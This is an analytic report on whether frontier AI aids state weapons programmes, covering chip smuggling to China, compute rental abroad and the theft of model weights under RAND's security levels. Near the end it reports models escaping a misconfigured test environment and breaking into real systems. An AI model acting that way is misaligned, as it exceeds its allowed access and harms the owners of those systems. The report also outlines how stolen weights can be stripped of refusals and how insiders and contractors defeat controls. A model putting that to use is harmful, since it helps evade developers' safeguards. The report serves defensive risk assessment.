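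The Russian case could be misread in the same way. One defendant's company allegedly handled both the server and the nuclear company's parts, but the Treasury describes these as separate transactions and does not say that the server went to Rosatom or that anyone ran AI on it. Rosatom also has a large civilian business, so even a confirmed delivery would not prove that the server was used for weapons work.

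Evidence of Chinese activity has similar limits. Researchers tied to the military have adapted open-weight models for conventional military uses, and the group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude for cyber espionage, but neither is evidence of work on weapons of mass destruction.

Different types of evidence establish different links between frontier AI and a weapons programme. A procurement notice from a weapons institute shows that the institute wanted something, but possibly for administrative work such as payroll. A scientific paper shows what its authors worked on, but that may not be weapons, since military universities also publish a lot of general computer science. A sanctions designation may state the purpose of a purchase, but governments usually do not publish the supporting intelligence. AI developers can see users' questions and the model's answers, which are the most direct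 evidence of use, but they have to infer who the users are. They cannot see how an institute uses a model that it runs on its own machines.

A state's general interest in AI is weak evidence that its weapons programme uses AI, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is an even chance that a certain programme uses AI on weapons tasks. If 95% of states whose programmes do so publish an AI strategy, and so do 85% of comparable states whose programmes do not, then finding a strategy raises the probability only from 50% to about 53%. A purchase record naming a weapons institute and a weapons task would be much stronger evidence. If investigators would find one in 20% of the true cases, and would wrongly believe they had found one in 2% of the others, then finding such a record would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%. Failing to find one would lower it only to about 45%,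 because most programmes that use AI would leave no public record.

Engineers in ordinary companies use AI to write code and summarise papers, and it would be odd if weapons engineers in a technically advanced state never did. An assessor can fairly say that some use is likely in Russia or China, but the report should label this as an inference from how engineers work. The inference also covers mainly routine tasks. Knowing that staff have access to AI does not establish whether it provides uplift on the difficult parts of a weapon. The cases in the table would leave all six states unrated for AI use on weapons of mass destruction.

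### Established nuclear powers and first-time builders

Two states can have the same overall rating but want different things from AI. An established nuclear power already has working weapons, experienced designers and records of past tests. It might use AI to speed up simulation, maintain old systems or improve missiles. A state building its first weapon lacks some of that experience and may also lack the material. It may want explanations and help with faults and finding suppliers.

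First-time builders and established nuclear powers also face different constraints. A first-time builder usually wants to hide that its programme exists, so sending weapons questions to a foreign company's hosted model would be risky even if the model answered them. Running a downloaded model domestically would be much safer. Russia is already known to have nuclear weapons, and the Treasury describes its stockpile as the world's largest and most diverse. Russia still has designs to protect, but an inquiry from one of its institutes would not reveal the existence of its weapons programme.

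The consequences of an error in the assessment also depend on whether the state is building its first weapon or already has an arsenal. If AI saves a first-time builder a year, other governments lose a year in which to negotiate or intervene. The same saving might give an established power an earlier upgrade to a force that can already destroy cities. That could still matter a great deal, for instance if the upgrade defeated missile defences, but a measure such as "time to first weapon" would miss it.

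It makes more sense to profile each weapons programme than each country, because a state does not always fit one profile. Pakistan has had nuclear weapons for decades, but it would be building ICBMs for the first time if it pursued them. North Korea has long experience of missile testing, but its hypersonic work is newer. Iran has produced highly enriched uranium but is not known to have built a nuclear weapon.

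### A taxonomy of threat actors

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project completed at Tsinghua University in June 2026, is meant to make such profiles explicit. It is for developers deciding whether to release an open-weight model, and it covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse. It has six attributes with 29 tiers in total, and a profile lists one tier for each attribute. A lone graduate researcher in microbiology, for example, scores 3 out of 5 for prior knowledge, 1 for money and 4 for time.

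Zhang's survey of 12 developers' safety policies shows the need for something like this. Some developers describe the actor they are concerned about in detail. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining either term, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor in these fields. In the wording Zhang quotes, only Google DeepMind explicitly mentions state actors. It does so for cyberattacks, but for chemical, biological and nuclear risks it refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

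Loose labels such as "moderate" can mislead badly. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang's taxonomy defines "moderate" finance as $50,000 to $1 million. It is hard to imagine a national weapons programme on that budget, so the two uses of the word must refer to very different actors. Stating a figure would at least make the disagreement clear.

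The taxonomy works poorly for states, though. Its top financial tier starts at $10 million, so it includes both national programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in Tokyo in 1995 after spending about $69 million in today's money. The top tier starts at 100 members for organisation and six months for time. A serious state programme would almost automatically reach the top tier for organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The six attributes allow 12,500 profiles, but fixing those four leaves only 25, which differ in technical skill with AI and prior knowledge of the weapon.

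This follows from the evidence behind the tiers. Zhang took costs largely from 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe and planning times from 272 American terrorism cases. Zhang also calls the top financial tier a preliminary attempt. Both worked examples, a lone researcher and a criminal gang of five, are non-state actors.

The two attributes that still vary are useful. Zhang argues that prior knowledge determines whether AI would serve an actor as a collaborator, a force multiplier or a way to fill gaps. This is much the same as the distinction between established and first-time programmes. An established nuclear power would score 5 for knowledge of warheads, and a first-time builder perhaps 3 or 4. Tests of a model should therefore use different tasks, and participants with different levels of expertise, for each type of programme.

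The taxonomy deliberately omits intent, because Zhang selected only capacities that would help an adversary cause harm. That suits a developer planning a test, who can assume a hostile user. A government assessor who made the same assumption would give France and North Korea much the same profile. To adapt the scheme to states, the assessor would have to add intent, subdivide the top tiers for money and organisation, and record whether the state has its own AI industry.

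## Chips and rented computing power as a route

To run its own AI model, a weapons programme needs chips or time on someone else's. Chips are easier to trace than files, and exporting the most advanced ones to China without a licence is a crime under American law, so the evidence on this route includes court records, press investigations and statistical estimates. Nearly all of it concerns China, so it is little help in judging how North Korea, Iran or Russia would obtain computing power.

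### From the chip designer to the remote customer

Nvidia, whose chips are involved in most of the known cases, designs its chips, but contract manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Companies such as Super Micro and Dell build the chips into servers, which they sell to data centre owners directly or through distributors. The owners may use the servers themselves or rent them to customers who connect over the internet.

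| Stage | What the company knows about the end user | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its large direct customers, and anyone the server maker names | Whether the named user exists and has installed the chips |
| Server maker | The buyer, and the end user whom the buyer declares | Ownership, payments, and whether the site could hold the order |
| Distributor | The next buyer | Where the money comes from and where the goods go |
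| Data-centre owner | Who occupies or rents the machines | Serial numbers and the tenant's ownership |
| Cloud provider | The account holder and whoever pays | The customer's ownership and how much computing it uses |

The chip designer and the server maker keep the best records, but they depend heavily on what the buyer tells them. The Justice Department describes an October 2023 order for servers, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The server maker noticed that one participant's company was based in China and thought it odd that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails. The chip designer then tried and failed to verify the end user of the chips for 600 of the servers.

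Customs officers have less evidence to work with. In a Los Angeles case, shipments for Malaysia or Singapore had paperwork that appeared valid, and prosecutors said neither destination needed a licence at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). But the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China instead of the stated end users, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. A seller or a bank could have noticed that mismatch.

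After delivery, someone has to visit the data centre and count the servers, and even a count can fail to detect diversion. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site, but prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China.

Diversion can also begin before a chip is finished. TSMC made nearly three million chiplets, the small dies that go inside a processor, for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm. The committee says Sophgo ordered them as its own products and passed them to Huawei, which US rules had barred from buying them. TSMC apparently did not know they would go to Huawei.

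### How many chips reached China

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told a House committee that there was no public evidence of it before then. By mid-2024 journalists had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

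*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the usual starting point for estimating the total number of smuggled chips. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws a random value for each unknown quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. The model covers smuggling through shell companies, which buy small lots from resellers, and through real cloud companies acting as fronts, which buy large lots and pass on some of the chips.

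CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, extends the count to the end of 2025. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about two and a half. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier reached a lower figure. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of all three estimates.

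| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

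Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. From the export side, it adds up publicly alleged cases, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounts them for false or exaggerated claims and scales the result up for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. From the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each handles and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, which gives about 700,000.

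Uncertainty about the detection rate is the main reason for the wide range. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists find 25% of diverted computing power, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper end at 60%). If, for illustration, the known cases really put 200,000 H100-equivalents in China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 800,000 at 25%, and 2 million at 10%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch AI drew partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

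The resale estimate has a similar problem because it multiplies an uncertain number of sellers by a wide range for each seller's annual volume, which produces a very long upper tail. For most of the period, Epoch AI uses CNAS's range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller.

Two of the 12 alleged cases, those involving Super Micro-linked sales and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 89%. The Megaspeed entry is based on an inventory gap, as the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 across its sites. The missing chips may have gone to China, or they may be somewhere nobody counted. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, according to HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

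The agreement among the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took part of its resale model from CNAS. The two halves of Epoch AI's estimate rely on some of the same newspaper reports and may count some of the same chips. Averaging the two halves narrows the published range, perhaps too much. Even so, it would be hard to argue that the true number is small. The lower bound would be about a fifth of the AI computing power that China had acquired by the end of 2025, and the upper bound more than half.

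### What prosecutors have alleged and what defendants have admitted

Three American cases give the clearest picture of quantities.

| Case | Allegation | Admitted in a guilty plea | Still contested or pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro-linked case, New York | Diversion of servers from purchases of about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025 | Ting-Wei Sun: three conspiracy counts and obstructing justice | Yih-Shyan Liaw pleads not guilty; Ruei-Tsang Chang is at large |
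| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Alan Hao Hsu and his company: smuggling | Charges announced against two other men in December 2025 |
| Greg Lui, California | Over $300 million of servers smuggled in 2023 and 2024 | Nothing | Charges announced in October 2026 |

The House committee wrote that the Super Micro defendants were indicted for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, but the Justice Department gives that figure as the value of the servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought. The department specifically says that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI assumes a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, citing other passages in the indictment that suggest most of the servers went there.

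The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026. His plea is much stronger evidence of a conspiracy than the indictment was, but it does not prove the charges against the other two men. Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro, is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which has cut ties with all three men.

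In the Houston case, the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash. The admitted amount is again smaller than the headline figure. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, based on the plea deal. They would be worth some $44 million at about $25,000 each, the price Epoch's list implies for other H100 cases.

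### Renting chips abroad

A customer can also use controlled chips remotely. A company in China, for example, can send data and programs over the internet to chips in Malaysia. None of the smuggling estimates includes this kind of use.

The House committee's April 2026 report divides its findings into what China can buy and what it must steal, and counts remote rental of computing power as buying. China can also buy chipmaking equipment, on which it spent $38 billion abroad in 2024, and AI chips that are licensed or below the export limits. Press reports cited by the committee suggested that more than 400,000 licensed H200 chips could reach Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The illicit methods the committee lists are unauthorised servicing of chipmaking machines, deception of manufacturers, chip smuggling, and the use of fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of American models. The committee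 concludes that penalties are too weak to deter any of these.

The committee's main example of rental is ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which was reportedly using a provider called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani's hardware had previously been worth about $100 million. By Epoch AI's conversion, those chips equal about 90,000 H100s, almost a third of the computing power in its list of alleged diversions. The committee also cites a report that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. Both examples come from the press, so the committee adds little evidence of its own here.

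The committee describes rental as a way of bypassing export controls and calls the restrictions on it "non-existent". Epoch AI gave a more careful description the same month, saying that such rental was generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. Those limits would barely affect ByteDance, but a military university on a sanctions list might well have to rent under another name.

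Other analysts doubt that rental is the worst option. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in an article listed by CNAS, argue that America should rent chips to China rather than sell them, because sales reduce its lead for little benefit. A provider can end a renter's access by closing the account, which is not possible once a chip has been sold. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, warns that when governments close lawful channels without offering a supervised alternative, buyers turn to smugglers and offshore providers. His evidence includes the Houston case, which shows that smuggling happens under export controls but not that it replaces all the chips they block. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so at least some buyers probably go without.

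Who owns the company renting the computing power also matters. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which went on to lease or sell advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The first sale in such a chain takes place within the United States, so a seller who checked only the delivery address would find nothing unusual.

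Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). ByteDance's reported project far exceeds that, but a weapons institute that wanted to run an existing model could easily stay below it.

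For secret work, though, renting computing power abroad carries much the same risk as using a foreign hosted model, because the provider could see who was paying and how much computing they used. Renting inside China avoids most of that risk. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, and in September 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Once smuggled chips are in a Chinese data centre, foreign authorities have little chance of learning who uses them.

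### Where the documented cases end

Eight criminal cases bear on who receives the chips: the three in the table, three other American cases (in Los Angeles, in Tampa and over the supposed Thai order), and one each in Taiwan and Singapore. None appears to name a weapons body or a military research institute as the recipient. The alleged buyers in the case against Lui include the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, but the agency is not identified. CyberScoop describes the buyers in Hsu's case as Chinese businesses. The other six cases mostly refer to unnamed customers or specify only that the chips were bound for China.

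Press investigations also usually lead to commercial firms. One broker told reporters about a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The AI developer DeepSeek was reportedly using several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. A senior American official confirmed this to Reuters in February 2026 and said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia.

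The House committee describes one case in which exports reached a military research body. Cadence Design Systems, an American software company, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million over exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university under US trade restrictions. The exports were tools for designing semiconductors, not AI chips.

Finding none in eight prosecutions is weak evidence that no weapons institute has such chips. To prove smuggling, prosecutors have to show that the goods left without a licence, but not what the buyer did with them. Chinese procurement records might reveal more. CNAS cites *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on the Chinese military's access to AI chips.

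Some analysts think the distinction between commercial and military buyers hardly matters in China. Under the policy of *military-civil fusion*, Beijing encourages civilian industry and the armed forces to share technology. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, claims in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that this policy will ensure that any private-sector innovation is rapidly weaponised. The House committee makes a similar claim about AI capabilities that Chinese firms obtain by fraud.

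The policy gives good reason to think a transfer could happen, because a Chinese firm would find it hard to refuse the army. It does not show that a particular transfer did happen, and the claim about "any" innovation is surely too strong. DeepSeek comes closest to a documented chain from restricted chips to military use. The committee says that DeepSeek's models benefited from restricted Nvidia chips, and FDD cites a March 2025 report that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's AI for non-combat duties. If both are right, computing power from restricted chips has helped the Chinese military, though the reported use did not involve weapons.

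### Whether more compute means more weapons capability

Export controls on chips rest on the idea that computing power is a reasonable proxy for dangerous capability. The best evidence for this comes from *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's performance improves fairly predictably as developers increase its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. Chips also seem to constrain Chinese developers in practice. CNAS reports that, of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 whose hardware is known, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

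In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that policymakers wrongly assume military AI needs as much computing power as frontier research. They say that small systems built for one task can provide much of what an army wants from AI. The Ukrainian military uses models with millions of weights, about a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models. These models run on small Nvidia computers with roughly one-fourteenth the computing power of an H200. Gupta and Reddie also describe *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

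These examples are convincing about conventional arms. If a country wants drones that recognise targets, restricting its supply of H200s will not do much to stop it, because recognising a ship in a photograph is a narrow task with plenty of training data. The examples are much less informative about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, where a programme might want a general model that can reason about an unfamiliar technical problem. That kind of ability has tended to improve with scale.

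Gupta and Reddie's other evidence is disputed. They say DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with export controls, and take this as a sign that better methods can make up for weaker hardware. The House committee says DeepSeek used restricted chips. If the committee is right, R1 is a poor example of what a developer can do without them.

How much the proxy misleads depends on the task. Computing power severely limits an institute that wants to train its own frontier model, but barely limits one that wants a target-recognition system. Running an existing open-weight model is closer to the second case. Gomes notes that people already run smaller versions of such models on consumer hardware, and that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

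If a weapons institute needed 500 H100s, that would be less than 0.2% of Epoch AI's lower bound for smuggling, so the institute's prospects would hardly depend on whether the true total was 290,000 or 1.6 million. It might not need smuggled chips at all. American officials estimated that Huawei could make up to 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and analysts generally compare its leading chip to the H100. A state that gave its weapons programme priority access to domestic chips could supply several such institutes.

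The total matters far more if the concern is a Chinese company training a frontier model that the military later adopts. Gupta and Reddie would rather test what a system can do on weapons-related tasks than infer it from the computing power behind it. That is clearly better for a weapons assessment where testing is possible, but customs officers have to make decisions about chips before there is a model to test.

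### Evidence for a high or a low vulnerability rating

The case for a high rating is strong for China, because even the low estimates involve a lot of chips and the checks seem to have failed at several stages. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) takes the Super Micro-linked case as a sign that companies cannot be relied on to police their own sales. Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged nine people over server exports, including three insiders, one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

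Enforcement funding has also been small relative to the smuggling trade. CNAS estimated the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases at about $140 million, compared with an annual enforcement budget of about $55 million at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

Some evidence also supports a lower rating. Few companies design or assemble these chips, the machines have serial numbers, and large orders leave payment and shipping records. Catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Both the server maker and the chip company questioned the supposed Thai order for 750 servers worth $170 million, and the House committee describes it only as an attempt. CNAS also thinks chip designers could add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, which would make a false inventory harder to maintain.

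Those controls work best against large orders, and a weapons institute could manage with a small one. The lack of a known military recipient affects the assessment of threat and consequence more than that of vulnerability, because the institute could use the same resellers as a commercial buyer. A high rating for China therefore seems right, though it is clearer that chips reach the country than who uses them there. North Korea and Iran are best left unrated. Both have long bought controlled electronics through front companies, but the chip cases do not show whether their brokers could obtain AI servers, or whether either state has tried.

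## Theft of model weights as a route

A weapons institute that has chips still needs a model to run on them. It can download an open-weight model, but closed models are more capable on average, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. A state therefore has a reason to steal a closed model's weights.

### What a thief gets

Stolen model weights work as soon as somebody runs them, while a stolen blueprint is useful only to engineers who can understand it and build what it describes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between weights and the techniques for training models. A thief who has only the techniques needs computing power, data and engineers to train a model with them.

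Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them freely and use the model without the developer's knowledge. Further training can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, and many other safeguards are not part of the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the company's protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, including real-time filters, later monitoring of conversations, and access controls. These protect Anthropic's own service, so they would not apply to a stolen copy.

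Stealing a model also saves the cost of training one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model costs less than $0.005 per thousand *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, which works out at less than $7 per million words.

The thief still needs hardware. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 13 of them just to hold one terabyte. The thief also needs engineers and details of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), although RAND thinks the weights might reveal those details.

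A stolen copy gets no updates. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old stolen model with an eighth of the original computing power, so the advantage of the theft would fade.

### RAND's attacker tiers and security levels

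Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale sorts attacks into five tiers of *operational capacity* (OC1 to OC5) and matches each tier with a *security level* (SL1 to SL5) meant to stop those attacks. RAND's 2026 study of training techniques uses the same tiers.

| Tier | Type of operation | People and time | Budget up to | Matching level |
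|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal gang, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but more access | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people with varied skills, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
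| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

To match defences to attackers, RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, including stolen credentials, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each tier of attacker against an ordinary technology company, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a method belongs to the lowest security level for which the method scored above 1 in the matching tier. If a method scored 1 for the first three tiers and 3 for OC4, the defence would first appear at SL4. Eight methods follow roughly this pattern, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

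Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of defence required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, but claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most OC5 ones.

Even a good system may fail against a persistent state. If it stops 95% of attempts and a state makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since defenders learn from the ones they catch, but RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

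The tiers describe operations rather than countries. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. If so, it could easily afford many OC4 operations, but the most expensive OC5 operations would each cost more than it spends in a year. North Korea would also need expertise and infrastructure that take decades to build.

The scale is least certain for state attackers, which matter most here. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states. The staffing figures may also be out of date. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes individuals using AI to sustain attacks on multiple victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A small team today might therefore manage what RAND expected of a larger one in 2024.

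### No confirmed theft on the public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have become public since. Intruders have breached leading AI companies in other ways, for instance by getting into Microsoft's email systems.

RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. This is consistent with the later finding if leaks don't count as thefts. A leak is also much easier to notice than a theft, because the files appear on the internet.

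A state that stole weights for a weapons institute would have strong reason to keep them private. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The developer might not know about a theft, or might know and not disclose it.

How strongly an absence of reported thefts suggests that a model has not been stolen therefore depends on who the thief would be. In an example with invented figures, an assessor starts with a 20% probability that a criminal gang has stolen a certain model, and such a theft would become public 80% of the time. If no theft is reported, the probability falls to about 5%. If the suspected thief is a state whose thefts become public only 10% of the time, the same 20% falls only to about 18%.

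The record is decent evidence that criminals are not passing around the best closed models, but it provides very little evidence about what a capable intelligence service holds. Secrecy is not evidence that a theft has happened either. Even a sudden improvement in a rival country's models would not prove theft, because its developers could have used distillation or made the advance themselves.

### What developers claim and what outsiders have checked

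The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Developers' actual security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this is probably becoming less common.

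Anthropic has published more than many companies. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February provides for regular risk reports and external review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi reads the policy as requiring security against insiders and recommending, with a reference to SL4, that the industry protect against chief executives too. On that reading, Anthropic's requirement for itself is close to SL3, and its recommendation for the industry is higher.

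An outsider can't easily check whether the company meets its requirement. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some details, partly to avoid informing attackers about current protections. That is sensible, but it leaves the public relying on the company's word. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) independently reviews part of the February risk report, but it covers automated research, not weight security.

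Outside checks are still fairly shallow across the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

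Some security testing happens privately. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that frontier developers hire for security assessments and simulated attacks. But no outside reviewer appears to have publicly confirmed a RAND security level for a named developer, so for now an assessor should treat the published levels as unverified claims.

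### Insiders and recruits under false identities

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. SL2 does not cover insiders, but SL3 does, partly by letting authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult and requiring several people to approve sensitive actions.

RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. An employee acting alone has good access but few resources. A state can supply the resources, and it might bribe or blackmail an employee or get its own candidate hired. Security that would stop an employee acting alone may therefore not stop one with a state's help. Each tier includes the capacities of those below it, so an insider working for an intelligence service belongs in OC4 or OC5.

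North Korean IT workers use false identities to get hired, mainly to raise money, and there is no public evidence that any of them has stolen a frontier model. To do so, a recruit would need to get access to the weights or find a colleague who had it. The risk therefore depends more on whether any job combines weak vetting with direct access than on how many people with false identities a company employs.

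Contractors add to the risk of theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, a restricted model that is one of the company's most capable. They took no weights, but Anthropic learned of the access only from an outside tip in April 2026.

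Better vetting would help, but companies may not be able to do enough of it themselves, since they can't search intelligence files to find out who a candidate really is. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of staff vetting, from basic checks to verified interviews with candidates and their references. They call this the strongest feasible private version of government clearance but are unsure whether it is enough.

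### Building a vulnerability rating

An assessor can build a rating from four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests lower vulnerability | Suggests higher vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| People and systems with access | Few people, few copies, restricted software | Copies on laptops, many partners and contractors |
| Claimed security level | At or above the expected attacker's tier | Below that tier, or no claim |
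| Independent testing | Outsiders with full access tried to take the weights and failed | Internal review only |
| Time to detection | Shorter than the time needed to copy the weights | Weeks, or discovery by chance |

The count of people with access should include anyone who can reach a machine that processes the weights, even if the company has not authorised them to see the files. This may include staff at other companies. The February risk report lists Anthropic models available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and versions for government users on Amazon's secret networks. Each host adds systems to protect, though a large cloud provider may protect them better than a small developer could.

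Whether a company detects a theft in time depends on how fast the weights can be copied. One terabyte, or eight trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to copy over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, and about 93 days if hardware limits the connection to a million. A company that needs three weeks to notice an intruder would be far too late in the first case but would have plenty of time in the second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly aims to make covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

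In the contractor case, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. An assessor should use the longer period, because a thief could start copying before anyone noticed the problem.

The four kinds of evidence should not be averaged. RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If a developer guards its main data centre very well but a researcher has a copy of the weights on a laptop, the laptop should determine the rating. Isolation also needs testing, since it can fail without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured third-party test environment let the company's models reach the internet and break into real systems. No weights were stolen there either, but somebody had wrongly believed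 that the environment was closed.

Every developer of closed frontier models is highly vulnerable to an OC5 operation, since RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 and there is no public sign that anyone has reached it since. A developer that claims SL3 should also be rated highly vulnerable to OC4 operations, unless independent tests show that its security is better than it claims. Developers that claim no security level are best left unrated against OC4, because their silence is consistent with either good or bad security.

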